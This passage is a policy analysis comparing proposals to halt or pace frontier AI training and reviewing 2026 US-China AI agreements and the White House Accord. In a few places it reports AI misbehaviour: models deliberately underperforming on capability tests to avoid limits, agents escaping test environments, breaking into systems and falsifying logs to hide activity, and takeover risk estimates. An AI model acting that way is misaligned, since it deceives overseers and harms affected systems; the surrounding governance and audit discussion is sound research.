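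The withdrawal clause further disadvantages a party that complies. A state may leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. If the United States found that China had trained in secret, and the council could not agree on a response, the United States could leave lawfully only by giving up its chips while China kept its own. The draft thus removes the injured state's ability to respond in kind, on which the models in the previous section rely, and substitutes sanctions and force.

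General treaty law might restore some of it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach by one party can entitle another to suspend the treaty between them. The draft does not explain how that right would fit with its withdrawal clause, and two rivals in a crisis would be unlikely to agree on the answer.

Scher and colleagues make exit so hard because, if a single ASI anywhere could kill everyone, a state that leaves to build one is as dangerous as a state that cheats. They admit that limits on withdrawal are difficult to enforce, and point to North Korea, which left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and accepted sanctions rather than give up its weapons programme. They mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing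 their licences. Either would give each party more to lose by breaking the agreement, but the switches would also let a government cripple its rival's data centres on a false alarm.

A related objection is that the draft leaves too many chips in the world. If governments destroyed the chips and dismantled the factories, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, and others would have time to react. Scher and colleagues reply that monitoring should be good enough, and that destroying the chips would mean losing the benefits of today's AI. Keeping the chips also lets each side threaten to resume training.

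### Other objections and the 2026 versions

The research restrictions are the part of the draft most open to criticism, since they would limit what scientists may study and publish. The argument for them is that a cap on compute alone would soon fail. If training efficiency kept improving threefold each year, inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which according to the draft is perhaps impossible and certainly undesirable. This is a good argument for restricting some research, but it does not show that governments could enforce the restrictions. A few people with ordinary hardware can develop a new approach to AI, and such small efforts are hard to detect, as the draft acknowledges.

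Another objection is that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that an uncontrolled race is riskier, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They would add safeguards such as narrow legal powers and multilateral control. Their answer is less persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely in the near future, who would see a definite loss of liberty in return for protection against a speculative danger.

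The 2026 summary keeps the main terms, including the three principal thresholds, the two-member council and the 12 months' notice. Leaving the thresholds unchanged seems inconsistent with the argument about improving methods. At threefold progress a year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP chosen for the methods of mid-2025 would have had to fall to about 3 × 10²³ by mid-2026 to keep capabilities at the same level. Under the treaty, the head of the technical body could make an urgent cut like this immediately, but it would lapse after 30 days if either the United States or China refused to approve it.

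### How a halt would end

The treaty would have unlimited duration. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, including a record of solving alignment problems over several years, a consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. The treaty's articles include none of these conditions. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk considerably but might not be enough, and that governments can always shorten a long halt later. They don't accept that AI could do alignment research quickly enough to make a long halt unnecessary, because early systems may be too weak for the job and more capable ones may be unsafe to use.

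In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) discusses how such agreements end, which he thinks earlier proposals have neglected. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a compute cap, but some states have not. He also assumes that signatories cannot switch off each other's chips, and that they comply mainly to protect their reputations. The cap would normally loosen in steps, and he calls a condition for raising it a relaxation condition.

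His survey covers arms-control and environmental treaties from 1922 to 2017, none of which states what must be achieved before its restrictions end. Their exit terms mostly deal with early withdrawal. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, had a 15-year term, could be extended by five years at a time, and let a party withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ended for everyone two years after any one party gave notice. Withdrawal clauses have also led to disputes, and many states still do not recognise North Korea's departure from the non-proliferation treaty.

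Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in this order of importance:

- **Accuracy:** whether the condition tracks the real level of risk, even when companies or states try to manipulate it.
- **Sovereignty:** whether a state that changes its mind has a plausible way out.
- **Verifiability:** whether everyone can tell that the parties have met the condition.
- **Precedent:** whether similar conditions have worked before.

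The order rests on the assumption that governments would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and would also expect large economic gains from AI. Strong fear makes them more willing to give up some sovereignty, but keeping the limits longer than necessary would mean forgoing some of those gains.

No condition does well on all four. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it has little to do with the level of risk. A record without serious AI incidents is also easy to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose, and safety under the cap is weak evidence of safety without it. Progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope, is the only condition that Finke rates high for accuracy, but it is harder to measure. He describes one system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours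 without finding a single method that drew harmful answers to all ten test questions. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that had made the first test its condition would have loosened the cap too soon.

Finke therefore proposes to postpone the choice. The limits would apply immediately for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. Those conditions would have to deal with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke borrows the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on ozone, whose members promised research first and settled binding limits later. His proposal puts the limits first because AI develops much faster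 than the ozone layer was thinning.

The plan puts an immediate stop ahead of a structural obligation and gives the institution a deadline, which the MIRI draft doesn't do. Its weakness is that an extension needs agreement, so a government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition and wait for the stop to expire. Finke recognises that developers would prepare for a known end date, for instance by getting ready for much larger runs. Under the MIRI draft, failed talks would favour a government that wanted the halt to continue, since it lasts until both the United States and China agree to relax it. Two governments might both accept a stop but disagree about how it should end, because one that feared being trapped would prefer a fixed term, while one that feared a renewed race would want the halt to continue by default.

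During the five years, a state could withdraw after extraordinary events on four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. Signatories would need to be able to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead of that country, and developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months. The notice period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

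The figure depends on the size of the cap, which Finke assumes is near what one US data centre contributes to a current frontier run. Under the MIRI draft's much lower cap, an outsider with 1,000 H100s could reach the limit in about 12 days, though its model would still be far behind the older models that the signatories had kept. Shorter build times or earlier warning from monitoring would also change the right answer.

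For a state whose partner has cheated, what it can keep when it leaves matters more than how much notice it must give. The MIRI draft requires a departing state to give up its chips, whereas Finke's clause would let it keep its data centres intact. Under Finke's clause, the state could therefore retaliate in kind, but only after four months in which the cheater could continue training.

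## Proposals that build oversight first or wait for a trigger

Finke would impose limits first and work out later when to lift them. Under other plans, governments would build the means of oversight while training continues, and restrict training only when a trigger, meaning a stated event or finding, occurs. Supporters of this order say that a halt would stop harmless training runs along with dangerous ones, and that rivals would have to accept it before they agreed on the danger or could check on each other. Oversight needs less initial agreement, and it produces test results that could persuade a doubtful government or show that the alarm was unnecessary.

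### From national law to an international agency

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, sets out a detailed plan of this kind in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He starts with national regulation and adds an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would promote frontier AI as well as monitor it. A chip agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) would support the agency.

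National regulation comes in four phases. In the first, companies tell the government about planned training runs above a compute threshold, usually 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. The regulator can then ask for risk assessments and eventually require its approval for each run, as regulators do for rocket launches. The second phase tightens security, because an assessment is of little use if a thief can copy the weights and strip out the safeguards. The third phase adds usage reports and audits of data centres, because a dishonest company could still train in secret. An auditor might send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late response could mean that a chip is busy with an undeclared run. In the fourth phase, independent testers examine finished models and the regulator can refuse to allow a release.

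Belfield's plan contains stops, but each applies to a single run or model. For example, a regulator would halt a run that a company had failed to declare, while its competitors continued theirs.

The international agency would grow out of the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models. The institutes would test the same generation of models to find out where their methods differ. They could then agree on common methods and secure ways to share results, and governments would turn these into standards at the regular AI summits. The agency would have nothing to monitor until those standards existed. It would then begin by comparing companies' published promises with auditors' findings, move on to monitoring chips remotely, and finally try inspecting the largest data centres.

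Alongside this work, a registry would record who owns each advanced AI chip. Belfield thinks it could start with reports from just six companies. Governments could then check the records by random audit and hold the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip. Later chips would have features that reveal their location or stop them working without a renewed licence. In the final phase, members would refuse to sell large quantities of these chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant.

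This last phase creates what Section 2 called an outside stake, something a party loses by defaulting. Advanced chips go out of date within a few years, so a country that stockpiled them and then defaulted would still lose access to each new generation. The stake works best on countries that depend on imported chips and can still buy them, but the United States already denies China the best ones. Belfield argues that his agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access. However, he expects the agency to consist of US allies without China, because of US-China rivalry, Chinese anger at the export controls and Western fears of espionage. His phases therefore build a strong coalition first and leave the bargain with China for later.

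Critics of an "IAEA for AI" object that governments do not agree about the danger of AI the way they did about nuclear weapons in 1957. Belfield replies that testing will supply the missing evidence. Another objection is that software is intangible. He answers that a trained model may be, but the chips and electricity needed to train one are not. That answer holds only while frontier training needs enormous data centres, which he states as an assumption.

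Speed is a harder problem. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, and notes that the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on its model for inspections. He says policymakers need not commit soon, since each early step is useful in itself and creates pressure for the next. But early steps can be reversed. His proposal builds partly on a US executive order that required companies to report large training runs, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, four months after the paper's date.

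### A pause that depends on a finding

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The United States and China would have to be parties, and the treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. Like the MIRI draft, it sets a compute threshold, but crossing its threshold leads to audits instead of a ban.

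The proposal doesn't specify a threshold and leaves the AI safety institutes to set and revise it. The thresholds in earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000. An error matters less here than under a ban, because a threshold that is too low only puts some harmless models through unnecessary audits. But a dangerous model could still escape auditing if the threshold were too high.

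Above the threshold, accredited private auditors would check a developer's security, its procedures for managing risk and whether its staff take safety seriously. The institutes or other public bodies would test the model during development, with access to its inner workings. If the institutes found that the model posed an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, loss of control or another malfunction, each state would have to enforce a pause in the model's development.

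Suppose a US company plans a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100 chips. The institutes have set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, with a test after every further 10²⁶. At the chip speeds the MIRI draft assumes, the tests are about 12 days apart.

| Day | Compute used (FLOP) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Private auditors have approved the company's security and risk management, and training starts |
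| 12 | 1 × 10²⁶ | The run reaches the threshold; the US institute tests the model and finds nothing alarming |
| 24 | 2 × 10²⁶ | The second test also finds nothing alarming |
| 36 | 3 × 10²⁶ | The model does worryingly well on questions about making pathogens, and the institute begins a three-week study with volunteers |
| 57 | 4.75 × 10²⁶ | The study shows that the model greatly helps non-experts; the institute finds an unacceptable risk and the US government orders a pause |
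| 60 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Training would have finished |

The pause takes effect when 95% of the training is done. It could still keep the company from finishing or releasing the model, but the dangerous ability already exists and a thief could steal the weights. Stopping the run on day 36 would avoid this, but every false suspicion would halt training for three weeks.

The treaty's provisions conflict on what should happen during those three weeks. Under them, the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which would justify a stop on day 36. But the treaty requires a pause only if the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk, which doesn't happen until day 57. Researchers also disagree about whether danger or safety should have to be proved. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove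 danger. He argues that a model that cannot do well on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is not the same as helping someone build a weapon. He therefore wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial with non-experts. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers demonstrate safety, as other high-risk industries do, although they concede that no developer can yet explain how its systems reach their conclusions.

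If the developer has to prove safety, the conditional treaty is close to a halt on training, because nobody can currently prove it. In 2024 the UK's institute said its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. If the institute has to prove danger, training continues while the evidence is incomplete. Both versions can be called "conditional", so negotiators could agree to the treaty and later find they had understood it differently.

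Countries may also have to trust each other's institutes, because the most revealing tests need access to weights and sometimes a security clearance, which an institute may have only for models from its own country. In the example, an American body decides whether a leading American company must stop. China would have to trust its finding on days 12 and 24 that nothing was wrong, and the United States would likewise have to trust a Chinese body. Scholefield and colleagues note that institutes would need to recognise each other's results, and suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion. However, a judgement that a risk is unacceptable is much easier to contest than an inspector's count of chips.

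The principle has wide support. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a similar scheme and cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. People who agree on this can still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous enough.

Scholefield and colleagues accept that governments may not sign a treaty until an incident frightens them. Until then, they want countries to introduce the parts of the proposal that don't need one, such as security audits, incident reports and a duty on cloud companies to identify their largest customers. These would make a later treaty quicker to apply. They do not say what would end a pause.

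### Asking for the brakes before deciding to use them

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* (2026). The letter warns that automated AI research could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing that research. It doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) points out.

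The reason for this order is the commitment problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarised the companies' position as being that no single developer can risk slowing down alone, and the letter adds that countries are under the same pressure. A decision to slow down would accomplish little if they had no way to carry it out together.

People who disagree about whether to slow down at all also support the request. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected signatories' statements in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). Dean Ball of OpenAI does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one, and would begin with the United States and China. His colleague Micah Carroll wants governments to be able to impose a slowdown, or even an indefinite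 ban, at short notice. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, would start with more openness inside the United States about frontier training and companies' internal use of their models, because voters and officials cannot decide on the pace of something they cannot see. At the same time, he would build the capacity for verifiable international coordination, though he accepts that it may never be needed.

Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter progress but thought it understated the danger. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control, and he doubts that better security or oversight would restrain a machine that could improve itself. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is soft but replies that using the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. He thinks security and oversight are necessary even if they are not enough, and that supporters can argue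 about what would be enough once governments have begun.

That reply makes sense for a letter meant to gather support, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty obligation. The letter doesn't name any tools or set a date or condition for using them, so a government could fund verification research for years and fully satisfy the request without ever slowing AI development. The early stages of the MIRI draft have the same gap.

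*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), published about a week later by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues instead that the United States could make its own companies slow down now with almost no further preparation. The government could require them to use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training, while officials prepared rules for resuming it. One such rule would reserve at least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research with published results. Another would let companies use AI in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The paper's ideal, which needs the most preparation, is a limit on the risk each company may create, as estimated by independent assessors.

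AI Futures Project would thus start with the simplest stop and build the institutions afterward. This fits the letter's claim that the world lacks the tools, because one government can order companies on its own territory to stop, while two governments need a way to check on each other. A domestic pause would not solve that problem, but the group expects it to slow China somewhat, because the American models and methods that Chinese developers could copy or steal would be less advanced. The group also recommends moving to an international arrangement as early as possible.

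### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei borrowed the letter's phrase for his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposes that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps need not come strictly in this order. Amodei wrote that passing laws takes time, so companies should set voluntary standards while legislators work (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, 2026).

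Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. OpenAI soon promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026). Amodei reported that by November Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators.

The model in Section 2 helps explain why a company could take this step alone. Hosting an evaluator takes staff time and means giving up some secrecy, but training continues, so a developer that moves first loses little ground to its rivals. It would lose far more by limiting its speed, and Amodei leaves that limit to the second step, where others would accept it too. Some agreements between companies on pace are legally difficult without government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. The evaluators would also make later promises easier to believe, because they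 would watch the training process as well as the finished model, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's employees.

Amodei's argument about timing is the best reason to wait for a trigger. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year would be much more useful now, since current models can deceive and cheat in ways that researchers can study. AI Futures Project similarly thinks a slowdown matters most late in the process, when more capable systems could help with safety research.

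This argument supports waiting only until the models are informative, and Amodei says they already are. He also thinks that within 6 to 12 months a badly behaved swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. On that estimate, the decades Belfield describes would be too long for a treaty, and even an ordinary legislative process might finish too late.

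Mowshowitz doubts that the first step is as solid as it sounds. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he writes that companies have let evaluators in but have not given them access to everything an employee could see, partly to protect intellectual property. He has found existing risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI revealing, but he worries that a company could easily game a legal requirement to write them, and he asks who would judge whether a report was good enough. He thinks embedded evaluators are a partial answer. An evaluator who can see a problem but cannot stop a run still depends on the company or a regulator to act.

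Amodei's last step has little support from the governments it needs. Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* newspaper described the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, as Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026). The order of the steps gives the Chinese objection some force, because Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation while keeping its export controls and its lead. China would then be accepting limits on its own training without relief from the restriction it most dislikes. Amodei replies that a slowdown must not let an authoritarian state overtake the democracies. This explains why the United States would want such terms, but China would still need a reason to accept them, and the only one may be a shared fear of an accident.

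### Who decides that the trigger has been reached

Governments can already act on a finding about a model when its developer is a domestic company. In the summer of 2026, US officials decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those that had led to restrictions on two Anthropic models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had to delay the full release and divide access into restricted tiers. This is evidence that a trigger can work quickly, but the officials restricted access to a finished model, which is easier than stopping training, and they didn't need any foreign government to agree.

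The wording of the trigger matters a great deal between rivals. Many of the 2026 proposals treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, as the point of greatest danger. Anthropic believes it could come soon and cites the growing share of code that AI writes. Sceptics in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* (2026) see a helpful tool and no cause for alarm. One of them, the computer scientist Mark Riedl, dismisses the talk as a "hype train". If a treaty took effect at the start of recursive self-improvement, its parties would have to settle this argument when one of them had the most to lose by conceding it.

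A numerical trigger leaves less to argue about, but developers can manipulate it. AI Futures Project warns that a company might train its models to do badly on tests of research ability to avoid stricter limits. It thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which tends to bring out hidden ability, and by using AI to search the company's work for signs of the manipulation. For its risk ceiling, it would average the estimates of several independent assessors so that no single one decided the outcome. The ceiling still depends on how much risk governments will tolerate. In the group's own illustration, the policy lowers the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40%, so the world would still be in great danger even if every company complied.

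A regulator can know how much compute a training run will use before it starts, whereas developers often discover what a model can do only after training or even after release, as Belfield points out. But compute is a crude measure of danger, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Scholefield and colleagues therefore use compute to trigger audits and a finding about the model to trigger the pause. This guarantees that audits take place, but they may not find a danger in time.

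Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank in Beijing, proposes shared risk terms and graded responses instead of a fixed red line. Grading lowers the stakes of each dispute, because a government would more readily admit a finding that led to extra testing than one that shut down its leading company. Shared terms would at least let two governments tell whether they disagreed about the facts or about the response. But a reluctant government could answer every finding with the mildest response available. Two governments could prevent this by agreeing in advance to tighten the response if a finding remains unresolved after a set number of days, so that the government under suspicion gains nothing by prolonging the dispute.

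## What governments agreed on AI in 2026

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. After their leaders met in Shenzhen in November, a US official said the two countries had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. None of these agreements limits the training of frontier models or lets either government inspect the other's data centres. Even the second preliminary stage in the MIRI draft would go further, by having each side warn the other before a major training run.

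### The dialogue and the incident channel

President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed this the following week, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At the time, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol", mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The one precedent was a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed.

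Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The seventh item of China's Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) is almost identical. But the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, and the Foreign Ministry promised it "in" November.

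Neither text defines an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Neither government's list limits incidents to that kind. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

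In a speech shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the dialogue should protect both countries from AI's risks and prevent misunderstandings between them. He also expected officials to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Belfield's plan goes further by having safety institutes in different countries test the same models.

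It is uncertain whether the November round took place. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that Bessent had said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi did discuss AI there, so either government could count their conversation as the promised exchange. China's official accounts of the meeting do not mention a session of the dialogue or the opening of the incident channel. About a week earlier, Bessent had said the two countries were still establishing that channel.

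Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. In September both governments recorded that the leaders intended to attend each other's summits, but set no AI agenda for Miami. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan. Any progress on AI there is more likely to come from a private meeting between Trump and Xi than from the summit.

### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

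Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

China's accounts of the meeting do not confirm this. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure AI always remains under human control. A longer report in Chinese, 杨 and 王's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), repeats this and adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Neither report mentions military decisions. No written statement released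 after the talks included the understanding either, according to the US broadcaster VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Bessent may well be right about what the leaders said to each other. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account, and Xi had already accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons. But China could later say that Xi had only endorsed a general principle, without contradicting anything it has published.

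Bessent's wording also varied within the interview. At one point he said humans were to be involved in "any military decisions", and at another he said only that nobody should launch a major operation without a human being involved. If an officer orders an attack and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets, the second version permits this because a human launched the operation. The first version would also require a person to take part in choosing each target.

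According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the two governments have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough, or to explain how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult because, from outside, a strike ordered by a person looks the same as one ordered by software. Even a military that intends to comply could gradually give up human control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

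Both militaries also have reasons to prefer a loose rule. Liao says China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an adversary. In September the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Neither side has much reason to rely on the understanding, as with any stop that nobody can verify.

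### What a warning line needs before it can work

Two governments can set up a telephone line in days, but officials can't use it to warn each other about incidents they don't know of. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He also thinks the line would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutes or new regulators.

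Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test environment and breaks into the computers of a hospital in Shanghai. The company has to notice the break-in and tell the US government, either because a rule requires it or out of goodwill. A US official then has to judge the incident serious enough to call Beijing, and do so before Chinese investigators conclude that the United States attacked the hospital. If the company stays silent, the US government may learn of the break-in from Beijing, and its assurance that this was an accident would then be hard to believe.

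Experts disagree on the threshold. Triolo thinks a likely threshold is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

The choice of threshold would have mattered in 2026. VOA describes an attack on Hugging Face by nearly 700 agents, which tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, and a breach of an Australian government health data portal by an OpenAI agent. If the targets had been Chinese, both incidents would have met Triolo's threshold, but whether they met Chan's would have depended on the damage. A low threshold gives earlier warning, but a rival learns something from each call about a company's models and security weaknesses.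 With a high threshold, the call may come only after damage such as a hospital shutdown.

Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks both leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command. This suggests several levels of notification, similar to Liu Chong's proposal for graded responses. Technical staff could exchange routine reports of unauthorised access, and the leaders would hear only about the worst cases.

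Uneven compliance would be hard to detect. If China sent no warnings for a year, the United States could not tell whether China had had no incidents or had concealed them. American companies disclosed several serious incidents in 2026, so the United States would probably have more to report, at least at first, and its officials might come to feel that it alone was keeping the agreement. But sending a warning is a much smaller sacrifice than halting training, and it could prevent a mistaken retaliation that would hurt both countries. By the arithmetic in Section 2, an exchange that requires little sacrifice relative to its value does not need to be split into many small steps.

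Expectations for the dialogue are modest. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do domestically to reduce them. Discussing domestic measures could be useful, since each government can make its companies report incidents without the other's consent.

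### The American lead and China's objections

Bessent treats safety talks and competition as separate matters. "We must stay ahead," he told CNBC in an interview that Frudd reported. He said Chinese models were behind AI-based cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American companies to remain at the frontier. On this view, a halt would weaken the country's defences as well as its economy. In September he told a congressional committee that restricting other countries' access to advanced chips was important, and accused Chinese developers of theft for using American models to improve their own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* (2026).

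On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. The new rule is meant to stop Chinese companies that cannot buy the best chips from renting computing power in data centres abroad. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, according to a reporter's summary in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026* (2026). The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the rule economic coercion and said it ran counter to the two countries' "common understandings". China's commerce ministry also objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

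The two governments therefore disagree about what counts as keeping the agreement. The September items on AI do not mention chips, so Washington can tighten the chip controls and say it has kept the agreement. Beijing sees the controls as a breach of the wider relationship within which it agreed to talk. Keeping the subjects apart has some advantages. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing suggested in May that separate meetings on chip exports might improve the atmosphere, and the leaders still discussed AI three days after the new rule. But relief from the chip controls is probably the most valuable thing the United States could offer in return for limits on training, and it cannot offer that in a dialogue that excludes chips.

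How much China would concede for that relief is unclear. Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, is the most advanced China can buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers have ordered few of them while the country develops its own. If Beijing would rather be self-sufficient, it has little use for more H200s. Its anger over the remote-access rule suggests it still values better chips, even if it has to rent them.

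Both governments have also rejected a deliberate slowdown, each arguing that it would help the other. Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's leadership and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. It links to an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*, so this is better evidence of the Chinese media's line than of a formal government position. Each government has some reason to object to an equal freeze, as Section 2 explained.

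The tone later softened. In September, Xi told Trump that the two countries could guard together against the misuse of AI. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. After the summit, he said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reported.

An international inspectorate would also face a dispute over the UN's role. White House science director Michael Kratsios said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Beijing wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A body with only the United States and China as members might avoid this dispute, but the United States would still have to let Chinese inspectors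 into its data centres.

### The White House Accord

The United States has gone further in an agreement with its own industry. In September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on safety controls. On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies set dates for parts of it, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA (2026):

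| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor alignment and keep models from accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for these internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

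The companies arrange most of the checking themselves. Each hires its own auditor, and the committee is part of its own board. The task force can ask about progress, but none of these milestones gives a government agency the right to inspect a company or penalise it for missing a date. Securities law governs a company's financial accounts, but it does not enforce a voluntary accord.

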